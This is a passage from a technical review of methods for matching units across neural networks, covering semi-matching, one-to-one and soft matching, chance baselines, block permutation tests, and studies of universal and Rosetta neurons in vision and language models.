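Rankings based on known answers also have limits. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two models with identical behaviour may work differently inside, so a measure could be penalised for correctly detecting the difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found in experiments that as representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that two representations supported nearly the same accuracy. But many pairs with low representational similarity also supported nearly the same accuracy. A measure can therefore be accurate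 about representations and still correlate only weakly with function.

One response is to combine measures. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) merged several into a single score, which recovered known groupings of vision models and known regions of the human visual cortex better than any one measure did. The merged score is useful for finding broad families, but it does not show which property two representations share. The paper recommends using the individual measures to identify that property.

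## Finding the best match when no correct match is known

When two networks start from different random seeds, there is no reason to expect unit 7 in one to correspond to unit 7 in the other. Both networks may have learned the same features in a different order, or one may have features that the other lacks. Researchers have to use the same similarity scores to pick each unit's match and to judge how good that match is. This inflates the measured similarity, because they chose the matches for their high scores. The size of this bias depends on the matching rule, the number of candidates, and the number of inputs.

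### Four rules for choosing a match

In this invented example, network 1 has three units, network 2 has four, and the scores are correlations.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fur unit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wheel unit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

*Semi-matching* takes the highest score in each row. It matches the dog unit and the fur unit to P and the wheel unit to R, for an average of 0.70. The result depends on which network the researcher starts from. Taking the highest score in each column instead matches P and Q to the dog unit and R and S to the wheel unit, which leaves the fur unit unmatched and lowers the average to 0.575.

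*One-to-one assignment* allows each unit only one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total. Of the 24 possible pairings here, the best is dog with Q, fur with P and wheel with R, which adds up to 1.9. The dog unit loses its best match, P, because moving it to Q lowers the total by only 0.2, while moving the fur unit from P to Q would lower it by 0.5.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* are two units that are each other's best match. Dog and P qualify, as do wheel and R. The fur unit is left unmatched because its best match, P, correlates more strongly with the dog unit. The rule has no minimum score, so wheel and R qualify at 0.4, even though fur and P do not at 0.8.

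*Soft matching* lets a unit divide its match among several partners. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, proposed it for comparing networks of different sizes. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from warehouses to destinations as cheaply as possible. Each of the *N_x* units in network 1 has a weight of 1/*N_x* to send, and each of the *N_y* units in network 2 must receive 1/*N_y*. If *P_ij* is the weight sent from unit *i* to unit *j*, and *c_ij* is their correlation, the score is

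$$s = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_x},\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_y},\quad P_{ij}\ge 0$$

In the example, each row has 4/12 to send and each column must receive 3/12. The best plan sends 3/12 from dog to Q and 1/12 from dog to P, splits fur evenly between P and S, and sends 3/12 from wheel to R and 1/12 from wheel to S. The score is low, at 0.525, because every unit in network 2 must receive its share, including S, which has no good match in network 1.

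| Rule | Dog unit | Fur unit | Wheel unit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching | P | P | R | 0.70 |
| One-to-one assignment | Q | P | R | 0.63 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | P | none | R | 0.65 (two pairs) |
| Soft matching | ¾ Q, ¼ P | ½ P, ½ S | ¾ R, ¼ S | 0.53 |

If the two networks had the same number of units, soft matching would give the same pairs as one-to-one assignment, unless there were ties. Khosla and Williams explain that this is why computers can find the best assignment quickly. Two layers of 100 units have 100! possible pairings, too many to try. Letting units split their matches turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves easily, and the best solution still doesn't split any matches.

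Semi-matching tends to make a network look similar to any much narrower one. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two three-unit networks, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a six-unit network, Z, that contains a copy of every unit in both. Semi-matching gives X and Y each a perfect score of 1 with Z, although they score 0 with each other. One-to-one assignment has the same problem here, because it can leave half of Z unused. Soft matching gives 0.5 for each comparison with Z, since half of Z's units have no counterpart in the smaller network.

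Semi-matching suits the claim that every feature in network 1 also exists somewhere in network 2. One-to-one assignment and soft matching suit the stronger claim that the two networks have the same collection of units. Mutual nearest neighbours suit the claim that some units recur.

### A best match always exists

Every row of a table has a highest score, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Suppose a unit has no counterpart among 10,000 candidates and the probe dataset has 1,000 independent inputs. Each correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√999, or about 0.03. A single unrelated candidate has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of reaching 0.12. But with 10,000 candidates, the chance that at least one does is slightly better than even, and the highest correlation averages about 0.12.

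| Unrelated candidates | Average highest correlation, 1,000 inputs | Average highest correlation, 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.012 |

These values assume that the candidates are independent and that their correlations follow a normal distribution. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the chance value by only about 50%. The number of inputs matters more, since using a hundred times as many inputs reduces the chance value to a tenth.

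The inputs have to be independent, though. A photograph supplies thousands of entries to a channel's activation profile, but neighbouring entries come from overlapping patches of the same picture. A thousand probe photographs may therefore provide little more than a thousand independent inputs, even if the profiles have millions of entries.

If the networks are unrelated, the average score under semi-matching is the average of these highest values, which is above zero. One-to-one assignment gives a somewhat lower average because two units can't share a partner, but it is still above zero.

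### How many mutual pairs arise by chance

Mutual nearest neighbours seem to guard against this, because a pair has to be the best in both directions. But many unrelated units pass. Suppose that each network has *N* units and that all the scores in the table are independent draws from the same distribution. A pair is mutual if its score is the highest in both its row and its column. The row and the column contain 2*N* − 1 scores between them, and each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(2*N* − 1). There are *N*² pairs, so the expected number of mutual ones is

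$$\frac{N^2}{2N-1}\approx\frac{N}{2}$$

Two unrelated networks with 1,000 units each would have about 500 mutual pairs. For pools of different sizes, the expected number is *N_x N_y*/(*N_x* + *N_y* − 1). The three-by-four table above has two mutual pairs, the number expected by chance.

Some researchers relax the rule and accept a pair if each unit is among the other's *k* best matches. With *k* = 5 and large pools of equal size, the same assumptions give about 3.8*N* pairs by chance.

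Real scores are not independent, so the true chance count can be very different from *N*/2. In the extreme case where every row ranks the columns in the same order, all the units in network 1 have the same best match in network 2. That network 2 unit has only one best match of its own, so there is only one mutual pair. Hubs and groups of similar units also lower the count.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared language models with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and vision models with up to 600,000. If scores were independent, the language models would have 20,000 to 1 million mutual pairs. They shuffled the positions in one model's activations, which kept each neuron's activation values but broke their alignment with the other model's. Only about 20 to 100 mutual pairs remained.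 A baseline of *N*/2 would have been too high by a factor of hundreds or thousands, so researchers need to simulate the chance count for the networks they are comparing.

### Scoring matches on fresh inputs

Researchers can remove the advantage of picking the highest score by choosing matches on one set of inputs and scoring them on another.

1. Split the probe dataset in half, keeping all the tokens of a document, or all the positions in a photograph, in the same half.
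2. Calculate the table of scores on the first half and choose the matches.
3. Score those matches on the second half without changing them.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

Splitting 1,000 independent inputs in half leaves 500 for choosing a match and 500 for testing it. The best of 10,000 unrelated candidates has an average correlation of about 0.17 on the first half, but the chosen candidate's correlation averages zero on the second. Using only half the inputs to choose a match makes the scores noisier. A true counterpart with a correlation of 0.1 would usually score lower than at least one unrelated unit on the first half, so this procedure would miss it.

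For mutual nearest neighbours, researchers can check which pairs are mutual in both halves. If all the scores are independent, each pair has probability 1/(2*N* − 1) of being mutual in each half, so the expected number of pairs mutual in both is *N*²/(2*N* − 1)², or about one quarter. Two unrelated networks with 1,000 units each would have about 500 mutual pairs in each half, but usually none in both.

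This procedure guards only against matches that arise by chance from the inputs sampled. If a fur detector correlates with a dog detector because most of the furry things in the dataset are dogs, the two will correlate in both halves. A unit that tracks contrast will also be a hub in both halves. Since the halves come from the same dataset, a good score on the second does not show that the match would hold on a different dataset.

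A large pool can still produce a high score without containing a counterpart. Suppose one network has a spaniel detector and the other does not. If the second network is wide, it may have dozens of dog detectors, and the closest might correlate with the spaniel detector at 0.5 on any sample of photographs. If it is narrow, it might have a single animal detector that correlates at 0.3. The wide network scores higher on fresh inputs because its best match is chosen from more features that resemble the spaniel detector.

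### Matching the units of four image networks

Li and colleagues used both semi-matching and one-to-one assignment on their four networks, which were based on AlexNet, an early image classifier. They compared each unit only with units in the same layer of the other networks. In the first convolutional layer, the best matches had correlations from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The two methods gave most units in that layer the same partner, especially units with high correlations.

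Where the rules disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same group of features. If one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, one-to-one assignment pairs the sixth face unit with an almost unrelated unit.

Good matches became rarer in the deeper layers, although the last convolutional layer partly reversed the trend.

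| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues chose and scored the matches on the same images, ImageNet's validation set. The networks had not trained on these images, but that does not replace holding some out from the matching. Reusing the images probably made little difference here, because the set has 50,000 photographs. Even if each counts as only one independent input, the best of 384 unrelated candidates would score about 0.013 on average. The sizes of the pools also cannot explain the trend across layers. A larger pool makes high scores slightly easier to find, but good matches were most common in the first layer, which has the fewest units.

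The study's main gap is that it has no baseline for units that respond to different but related features. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 is far beyond sampling noise, but it could still come from two units that both respond to bright, busy parts of a picture.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a unit with no one-to-one counterpart could correspond to a few units together. They trained a model to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, predictions that used an average of 4.7 units had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty, when the model could use all 96 units. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. The heaviest penalty gave errors of about 0.5 in both layers.

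So some features that look unique to one network may exist in the other, spread over several units. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not say why. The networks may have learned different features there, or the prediction model may have failed to train.

### Why a later study found almost no matches

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained VGG and ResNet image networks from different seeds and found that similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Yet their definition of a match was looser in one respect, because it allowed groups of units to match other groups.

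Suppose X is a group of units in one network and Y is a group in the other. The groups match if a weighted sum of the profiles in Y can reproduce the profile of every unit in X, and the reverse is also true. The error may be no more than a fraction ε of the length of the profile being reproduced. To find the largest match in a layer, the researchers start with all the units in both networks. They delete any unit that the other side cannot reproduce, and repeat until no more deletions are necessary. The *maximum matching similarity* is the share of units left:

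$$s(\varepsilon)=\frac{|X^*|+|Y^*|}{|\mathcal{X}|+|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here X\* and Y\* are the surviving groups, and the denominator counts all the units in the two layers.

Much of the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues probably comes from the threshold. The smallest possible error in reproducing one unit's profile from a single other unit is √(1 − *c*²) times the profile's length, where *c* is the cosine similarity between the two. Two single units therefore match at threshold ε only if *c* is at least √(1 − ε²).

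| Allowed error ε | Cosine needed for a single pair |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 |
| 0.866 | 0.5 |

Even a pair with a cosine of 0.9 leaves an error of 0.44. Cosine and correlation are different measures, but the two tables' criteria for a match are still far apart. Two units with a similarity of 0.6 would count as matched above 0.5 in the table from Li and colleagues, but would fail at every ε up to 0.8 in this table.

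The deletions make the test even stricter. If a unit in one network can be reproduced only with the help of a particular unit in the other, and that second unit drops out because it has no match, the first must drop out too. Deletions don't spread this way with one-to-one correlations.

The two sets of results also overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues found good matches mainly in the first two layers. Wang and colleagues also found relatively high similarity close to the input, which they attributed to early filters having few parameters and so less room to differ. Both studies found few good matches in the middle of the network. Wang and colleagues found some similarity close to the output, and argued that accurate networks must have similar late layers because their outputs have to agree. But this similarity involved large groups of units, and almost no single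 unit or small group had a close counterpart in any layer.

Wang and colleagues' low scores could mean either that the networks learned different representations or that the measure is a poor one, and they left this question open. Kornblith and colleagues later found that such networks share mainly their large-variance directions. This supports the second explanation, at least in part, because a test that has to reproduce each profile almost exactly can fail because of the weaker directions.

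High scores on this measure also need careful interpretation, because Wang and colleagues found some similarity even between two untrained networks. They attributed it to both networks' starting weights coming from the same distribution.

### Above chance in deeper layers

A low score can still be higher than chance. Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether single units in deeper layers agree more than the layer's overall geometry would produce. As a control, they rotated one network's activations, which keeps the layer's geometry but mixes its units together. If the networks share only the geometry, the rotation should not systematically change the score.

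The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late convolutional layers. This held for two ResNet20 networks that differed only in seed, for a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100. Single units therefore resemble units in other networks more than expected by chance, even across architectures and training datasets.

This is compatible with the near-zero scores in Wang and colleagues' study. Soft matching averages partial similarities, so if the units in many pairs are slightly similar, the average can be above chance even when no pair is close to identical. Khosla and Williams suggest that the cause is the nonlinear step after each layer, such as setting negative values to zero. The network applies this step to each unit separately, so individual units are not interchangeable with arbitrary mixtures of units.

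### Rosetta neurons

The studies so far mostly compare networks with similar designs and tasks. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for shared units across eight vision models trained in very different ways, including image classifiers and image generators. The search had four steps.

1. Generate 1,600 images with one of the image generators and show them to the other models.
2. Correlate the activation maps of every unit in the generator with those of every unit in another model, across all images and positions, and keep the pairs that are among each other's five best matches.
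3. Keep the generator units that have a partner in every model.
4. Group generator units that match each other, since several may respond to the same thing.

About 50 concepts typically remained, including parts of animals, colours and outlines. The paper gives no chance baseline for the number of matches. If the scores were independent, the top-five rule would exclude few units, and most generator units would have a partner in every model by chance. The shuffling experiment with mutual best matches suggests that the real chance count would be much lower, but it cannot be calculated from the formula.

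The paper acknowledges a risk of spurious correlations. In one example, a pair of units seemed to respond to dogs' tongues, but both also responded to a dog whose tongue was not visible, at the place where it would normally be. The units responded similarly, but "dogs' tongues" was the wrong description of their shared feature.

Some evidence suggests that the matches carry useful information. When the researchers searched for a generator input that would reproduce a given photograph, adding the matched units as a guide improved a standard measure of pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The comparison did not include a guide made of randomly paired units, so how much of the gain came from the matching is unclear.

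Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing baselines and studied how the number of Rosetta neurons changes with model size. They used mutual best matches (*k* = 1) and compared neurons across all layers. They ran language models from four families, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on the same text of about 10 million tokens. Because the families divide text into tokens differently, they aligned the activations by the text each token covered.

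In both language and vision models, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Across the language models, the total grew fiftyfold, which at these exponents means roughly 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons. Their share of all neurons therefore falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was.

Two baselines make it unlikely that larger pools alone caused the growth. Untrained networks and trained networks with shuffled inputs both produced few matches, and neither count grew systematically with size. Changing *k* altered the number of matches in the trained networks, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range.

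Neither baseline tests whether matched neurons respond to exactly the same feature. As two trained networks grow, they could contain more related detectors, and the closest of these could become mutual best matches without detecting the same feature.

Dravid and colleagues found signs that the matches are correct rather than merely close. In the Pythia family of language models, they measured how strongly each neuron's output weights favoured a small set of tokens. Matched neurons were more selective in larger models, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero. This measure uses weights, while the matches were based on activations, so it does not simply repeat the matching score.

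They also used a single matched neuron that responded to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. The neuron's selection scored 0.98 on F1, which combines accuracy and completeness and has a maximum of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. Training GPT-2 further on the matched neuron's selection worked almost as well as training it on the correctly labelled JavaScript. But the comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, and the researchers had chosen the matched one for its response to JavaScript.

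## What a chance baseline assumes

Dravid and colleagues' shuffle gave far fewer mutual matches by chance than the formula for independent scores, because the two methods are based on different assumptions. Every chance baseline removes some relation between two networks and keeps the rest, so a result above the baseline is evidence only for the relation that was removed.

| Baseline | What it destroys | What it keeps | Question it answers |
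|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | The pairing of one network's responses with the other's | Each unit's own activation values | Are the units related at all? |
| Shuffled match assignments | Which match belongs to which query | Every similarity score | Do these pairs score higher than other pairings of the same units? |
| Randomly rotated activations | The individual units | The geometry of the layer | Do single units match better than arbitrary directions? |
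| Untrained networks | Everything learned in training | The architecture, the inputs and the distribution of starting weights | Does the similarity come from learning? |

Shuffled inputs are usually the easiest baseline to beat, because almost any shared cause can push a correlation above it. For example, two units that both respond to bright pictures will correlate far above the shuffled value. The baseline also depends on how researchers shuffle the inputs. Reordering them once for a whole network preserves the correlations among its units, including any hubs and near-duplicates. If researchers instead reorder the inputs separately for each unit, they remove those correlations too, and the baseline describes a pool of unrelated candidates that no real network contains.

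Shuffling the match assignments accounts for causes of similarity that all the pairs share, but it works only if researchers did not choose the matches using the scores they are testing. One-to-one assignment picks the pairing with the highest total score, so no reshuffling can score higher, even when the networks have nothing in common. This baseline therefore needs matches that are already known, or fresh inputs for testing the chosen ones.

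A random rotation mixes a layer's units but preserves the distances between its responses to different inputs, so it is useless as a baseline for any score that depends only on those distances. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, avoided this problem by examining how a score depends on single units. They predicted one person's brain-scan responses from a vision model's activations, then predicted them again using only the units with the largest weights. They repeated this with ten random rotations and with a rotation onto the layer's principal components, which pack as much variance as possible into a few directions.

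In some models, a small set of original units predicted the brain responses much better than a small set of rotated ones. In a few transformers, the original units did as well as the principal components, although the outputs of the layers tested pass through no nonlinear step. Such a step, which Khosla and Williams had suggested is what makes individual units special, therefore can't be the only cause. The training method also mattered, since the same architecture had more specialised units after training on captioned or unlabelled images than after ordinary training on labelled ones.

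Untrained networks can agree because they have similar designs and receive the same images. Mahner and colleagues checked whether this agreement resembles the agreement among trained models. The correlation between universality and success at predicting activity in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects, was 0.74 among trained models and 0.06 among untrained ones.

But besides lacking learned features, an untrained network may have activations that differ from a trained network's in size and in how many directions they vary along, and either difference can change a similarity score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning demonstration that found "activity" in a dead fish, recommends testing interpretability results against several null models. It suggests fully randomised weights, rotations and shuffled labels, along with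 two milder changes, which are randomising one block of a network and using partly trained checkpoints. The milder changes keep more of the trained network, so they can be used to test narrower questions.

### A match that beats one baseline and not the others

In this invented example, units A and B belong to network 1, and units P and Q belong to network 2. P detects dogs and Q detects outdoor scenes. A adds the two signals, and B subtracts one from the other.

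| Photographs | A | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dogs outdoors | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 dogs indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 other outdoor scenes | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 other indoor scenes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four pairs of units across the two networks have an absolute correlation of 0.71. Shuffling the 4,000 photographs gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The units are clearly related, because 0.71 is about 45 standard deviations above chance.

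Shuffling the assignment gives a different result, because pairing A with P and B with Q averages 0.71, and so does pairing A with Q and B with P. Rotation is even less favourable. After a random rotation of network 2, the absolute correlation between A and its best match averages 0.90 and never falls below 0.71. A rotation of 45 degrees turns P and Q into exact copies of A and B, up to scale and sign. The two networks hold the same information about dogs and outdoor scenes, but P matches A no better than an arbitrary direction would.

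The rotated value is high here because the layer has only two dimensions. If a layer instead had 4,096 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and some weighted sum of them reproduced A exactly, the rotated unit that best matched A would correlate with it at only about 0.06. Real layers vary mostly along a few directions, which raises this figure, so researchers have to measure it.

### The permutation p-value

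Once researchers have chosen what to shuffle, they repeat the shuffle *K* times and recalculate the statistic each time. If *b* of the shuffled results are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{K+1}$$

With 999 shuffles, of which four do at least as well as the real data, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

The added one counts the real data. If the relation under test is absent, the original order is one more possible order, so its result belongs in the null distribution with the shuffled ones. The observed result is then equally likely to have any rank among the *K* + 1 results. The p-value is its rank divided by *K* + 1, with ties counted against it. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact, under some technical conditions, when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original.

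Many software packages leave out the added one and return *b*/*K*, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) calculates that most published permutation p-values are too small by about 1/*K* for this reason. The error hardly matters for a single test with a p-value of 0.03, but it matters a great deal when testing thousands of units, because the usual correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which leaves a p-value of zero unchanged.

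The formula also gives the minimum number of shuffles a study needs. To test 1,000 units and keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, a researcher might require a p-value of 0.00005 for each unit. No unit can reach a p-value that low with fewer than 19,999 shuffles, however strong its match.

### When the inputs are not interchangeable

The argument for adding one assumes that, if the relation under test were absent, every shuffled order would be as likely as the real one. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. *Multi-level block permutation* defines it as the condition that shuffling leaves the joint distribution of the errors unchanged. Photographs drawn independently from a large collection are exchangeable, but the tokens of a document are not, because neighbouring tokens share a language, a subject and often a sentence.

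Suppose a probe dataset contains 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. One unit is active throughout documents in French, and a unit in another network is active throughout documents about law. If the two properties are unrelated, the correlation between the units averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, because the dataset effectively has only 100 independent inputs. Shuffling all 100,000 tokens individually gives a standard deviation of 0.003, so an accidental correlation of 0.10, which is ordinary for 100 documents, would look more than 30 standard deviations above chance.

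Repeated images cause the same problem. If each of 100 images appears 12 times, the probe dataset has 1,200 rows but only 100 different images. Shuffling the rows individually gives a standard deviation of 0.03, but the correct value is again about 0.10.

The repair is to shuffle in blocks. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes two ways of doing this.

- *Whole-block shuffling* swaps entire blocks and leaves the order inside each one alone. In the example, researchers would swap documents, or move all 12 copies of a photograph together. This restores the standard deviation of 0.10. The blocks must be the same size, so researchers might take the first 1,000 tokens of every document.
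- *Within-block shuffling* reorders the entries inside each block and never moves them between blocks. It keeps each document's average activation, so it tests whether two units agree from token to token within documents. The French unit and the law unit are constant within each document, so every shuffle would reproduce their correlation exactly and the p-value would be 1.

Shuffling whole blocks slightly changes what the test counts as chance. Gurnee and colleagues found that some language-model neurons respond to a token's position in the text. If every block starts at the beginning of a document, two position neurons will still correlate after any swap of documents, and the test will count their agreement as chance. Shuffling within blocks destroys that agreement, but its p-values are only approximate because neighbouring tokens in a document depend on each other.

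Researchers who are unsure about the dependence can run more than one kind of shuffle. *Perturbation* (2026) did this for seven untrained copies of the language model RoBERTa-large. For each copy, it recorded how much a change made for one item carried over to another in a 33-by-33 table, then tested whether the same columns stood out in all seven tables. Shuffling whole columns gave a p-value of 0.720, and shuffling every cell gave 0.725, with 10,000 shuffles each, so neither test found a pattern.

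The two tests can disagree. In an extreme case where all the cells in each column have the same value, the correlation between two unrelated tables has a standard deviation of about 0.18, but shuffling single cells would give an estimate of 0.03.

### Neurons in five GPT-2 models

Gurnee and colleagues built their count of universal neurons on a rotation baseline. They took a neuron *i* in one model, *a*, calculated its correlation with every neuron in another model, *m*, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest value. Then they multiplied the activations of each layer in *m* by a matrix of random normal numbers and searched again. The random matrix turns each neuron into a random weighted sum of all the neurons in its layer. The *excess correlation* is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the other four models:

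$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\right)$$

Here ρ is a correlation with a real neuron and ρ̄ is a correlation with a randomly mixed one. If a neuron's best correlations average 0.75 with real neurons and 0.20 with mixed ones, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this number was above 0.5.

The baseline searches as many candidates as the real comparison does, so a large candidate pool can't explain a high excess over the baseline. The random matrix is only roughly a rotation, because it stretches some directions and shrinks others, but it removes whatever is special about individual neurons. The baseline doesn't test for learning, because the activations it mixes come from a trained model.

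In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed the threshold. The paper gives 1.23%, which would be about 1,209 neurons, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion. The neuron counts for the other two models in this table follow from their architectures.

| Model | Neurons | Share universal | Number universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
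| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but left the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT2-small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, yet their shares of universal neurons differ by a factor of three. Dravid and colleagues later found that as models grew, the share of matched neurons fell but the number rose. In Gurnee and colleagues' results, both the share and the number fell from the smaller GPT-2 model to the larger one, though the two studies define a match differently.

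Universal neurons tended to have similarly good matches in all the other models. Among neurons above the threshold, the best correlation averaged only 0.105 higher in the most favourable of the other models than in the least favourable. These neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as a detector for one specific feature would be, while other neurons' values were closer to a normal distribution. A random weighted sum of thousands of neurons also tends towards a normal distribution, so the baseline probably gives selective neurons an advantage, which seems fair in a test of whether single neurons matter.

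### Why 1% of neurons does not mean 1% of features

It's tempting to read these figures as saying that two language models share about 1% of their features. There are several reasons not to.

The threshold is far above chance. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.65 and a baseline of 0.20 has an excess of 0.45 and falls below the threshold, even though 0.65 is far more than a random mixture achieves. A neuron with a near-perfect match of 0.90 also falls below it if its baseline is 0.45. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

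The test also counts neurons, and a feature may not have its own neuron. In the invented example, both networks detect dogs and outdoor scenes, but a test of single units against a rotation finds no shared features. *Zoom In* describes a car feature spread over several dog neurons in a real network, and a second network could easily spread the same feature differently.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows how much the choice of directions can matter. It used a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy of the small language model Pythia-70M to read the activations of copies trained with other seeds. Depending on the place in the network, between 0 and 8.3% of the autoencoder's features had a correlation above 0.5 between two copies. Rotating the second copy's activations to fit the first's raised the share to between 15.1% and 50.8%. The gain may be smaller for neurons like those Gurnee and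 colleagues studied, because these activations came from the stream that carries information between layers, where there is less reason to expect individual units to differ from other directions. Fitting a rotation can also create some agreement by itself, so the result needs a chance baseline that fits the rotation to shuffled data.

Duplicates cause an error in the opposite direction. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text, and many other universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model. The 1,253 universal neurons may therefore represent far fewer features. The percentage of neurons that are universal shouldn't be read as either a high or a low estimate of the share of common features. Gurnee and colleagues took that percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does.

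### Universal neurons during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same baseline to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons that counted as universal.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
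| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons had formed by the earliest checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. The threshold affects their number much more than training time does. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the count.

The 5.71% is not comparable to the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's excess correlation over four other models before applying the threshold. Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models and then averaged the percentages, so a neuron could count as universal with one model and not with another.

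More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers. If universality at one checkpoint were independent of universality at the next, the figure would be about 6%. But each checkpoint is trained from the one before, so a neuron that changes slowly will keep its matches. The persistence shows that these neurons are stable, which is a weaker finding than the same overlap between separate training runs would be.

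Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than doing the same to non-universal neurons. They describe the comparison group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total. It would be very surprising if a model could lose that many neurons with little effect, so the result needs an independent check.

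### Matching topics in ChatGPT discussions

A shuffle can also set the threshold for a match instead of giving a p-value for the whole comparison. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 128 features of the posts, such as login problems or emotional attachment to the chatbot. To check whether the features depended on this method, they extracted 128 more with each of two older methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis, and matched the sets.

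1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every feature in one set and every feature in the other, across all the posts.
2. Shuffle each feature in the second set separately across the posts, recalculate the similarities, and find the best one-to-one assignment.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and collect the similarities of all the pairs that the assignments choose.
4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these chance similarities, and link every real pair that reaches it.
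5. Sort the links into one-to-one matches, features that split into several, and features that merge.

| Compared with | One-to-one matches | Autoencoder features in splits or merges | Autoencoder features with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 83 | 39 | 6 |
| Principal components | 76 | 42 | 10 |

This design is strong because it repeats the assignment after every shuffle. Shuffling also corrects for the scale of the scores. By the paper's definitions, k-means activations are zero or negative and the autoencoder's are zero or positive. Unless the researchers rescaled them, every cosine between the two sets would be zero or negative, and only a comparison with shuffled data could show which pairs match.

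The threshold is still easy to pass. Shuffling each feature separately breaks up groups of related features, so the baseline contains no near-duplicates. The threshold is also a quantile of all the chance pairs, so some of them exceed it. If it were the 95th percentile, about six of the 128 pairs in each shuffled assignment would pass. Using a quantile of the highest similarity from each shuffle would guard against even one false match.

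Posts aren't fully exchangeable either. The popularity of topics on the forum rose and fell over three years, so two unrelated topics that were popular in the same months would correlate. Shuffling posts within each month would keep those trends in the baseline.

These problems probably matter little for the main conclusion, since features such as emotional support appeared under all three methods. That agreement shows that the features don't depend on the autoencoder. They could still depend on the OpenAI model that produced the numerical summaries of the posts, because all three methods used the same summaries.

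### An untrained network that seemed to beat a trained one

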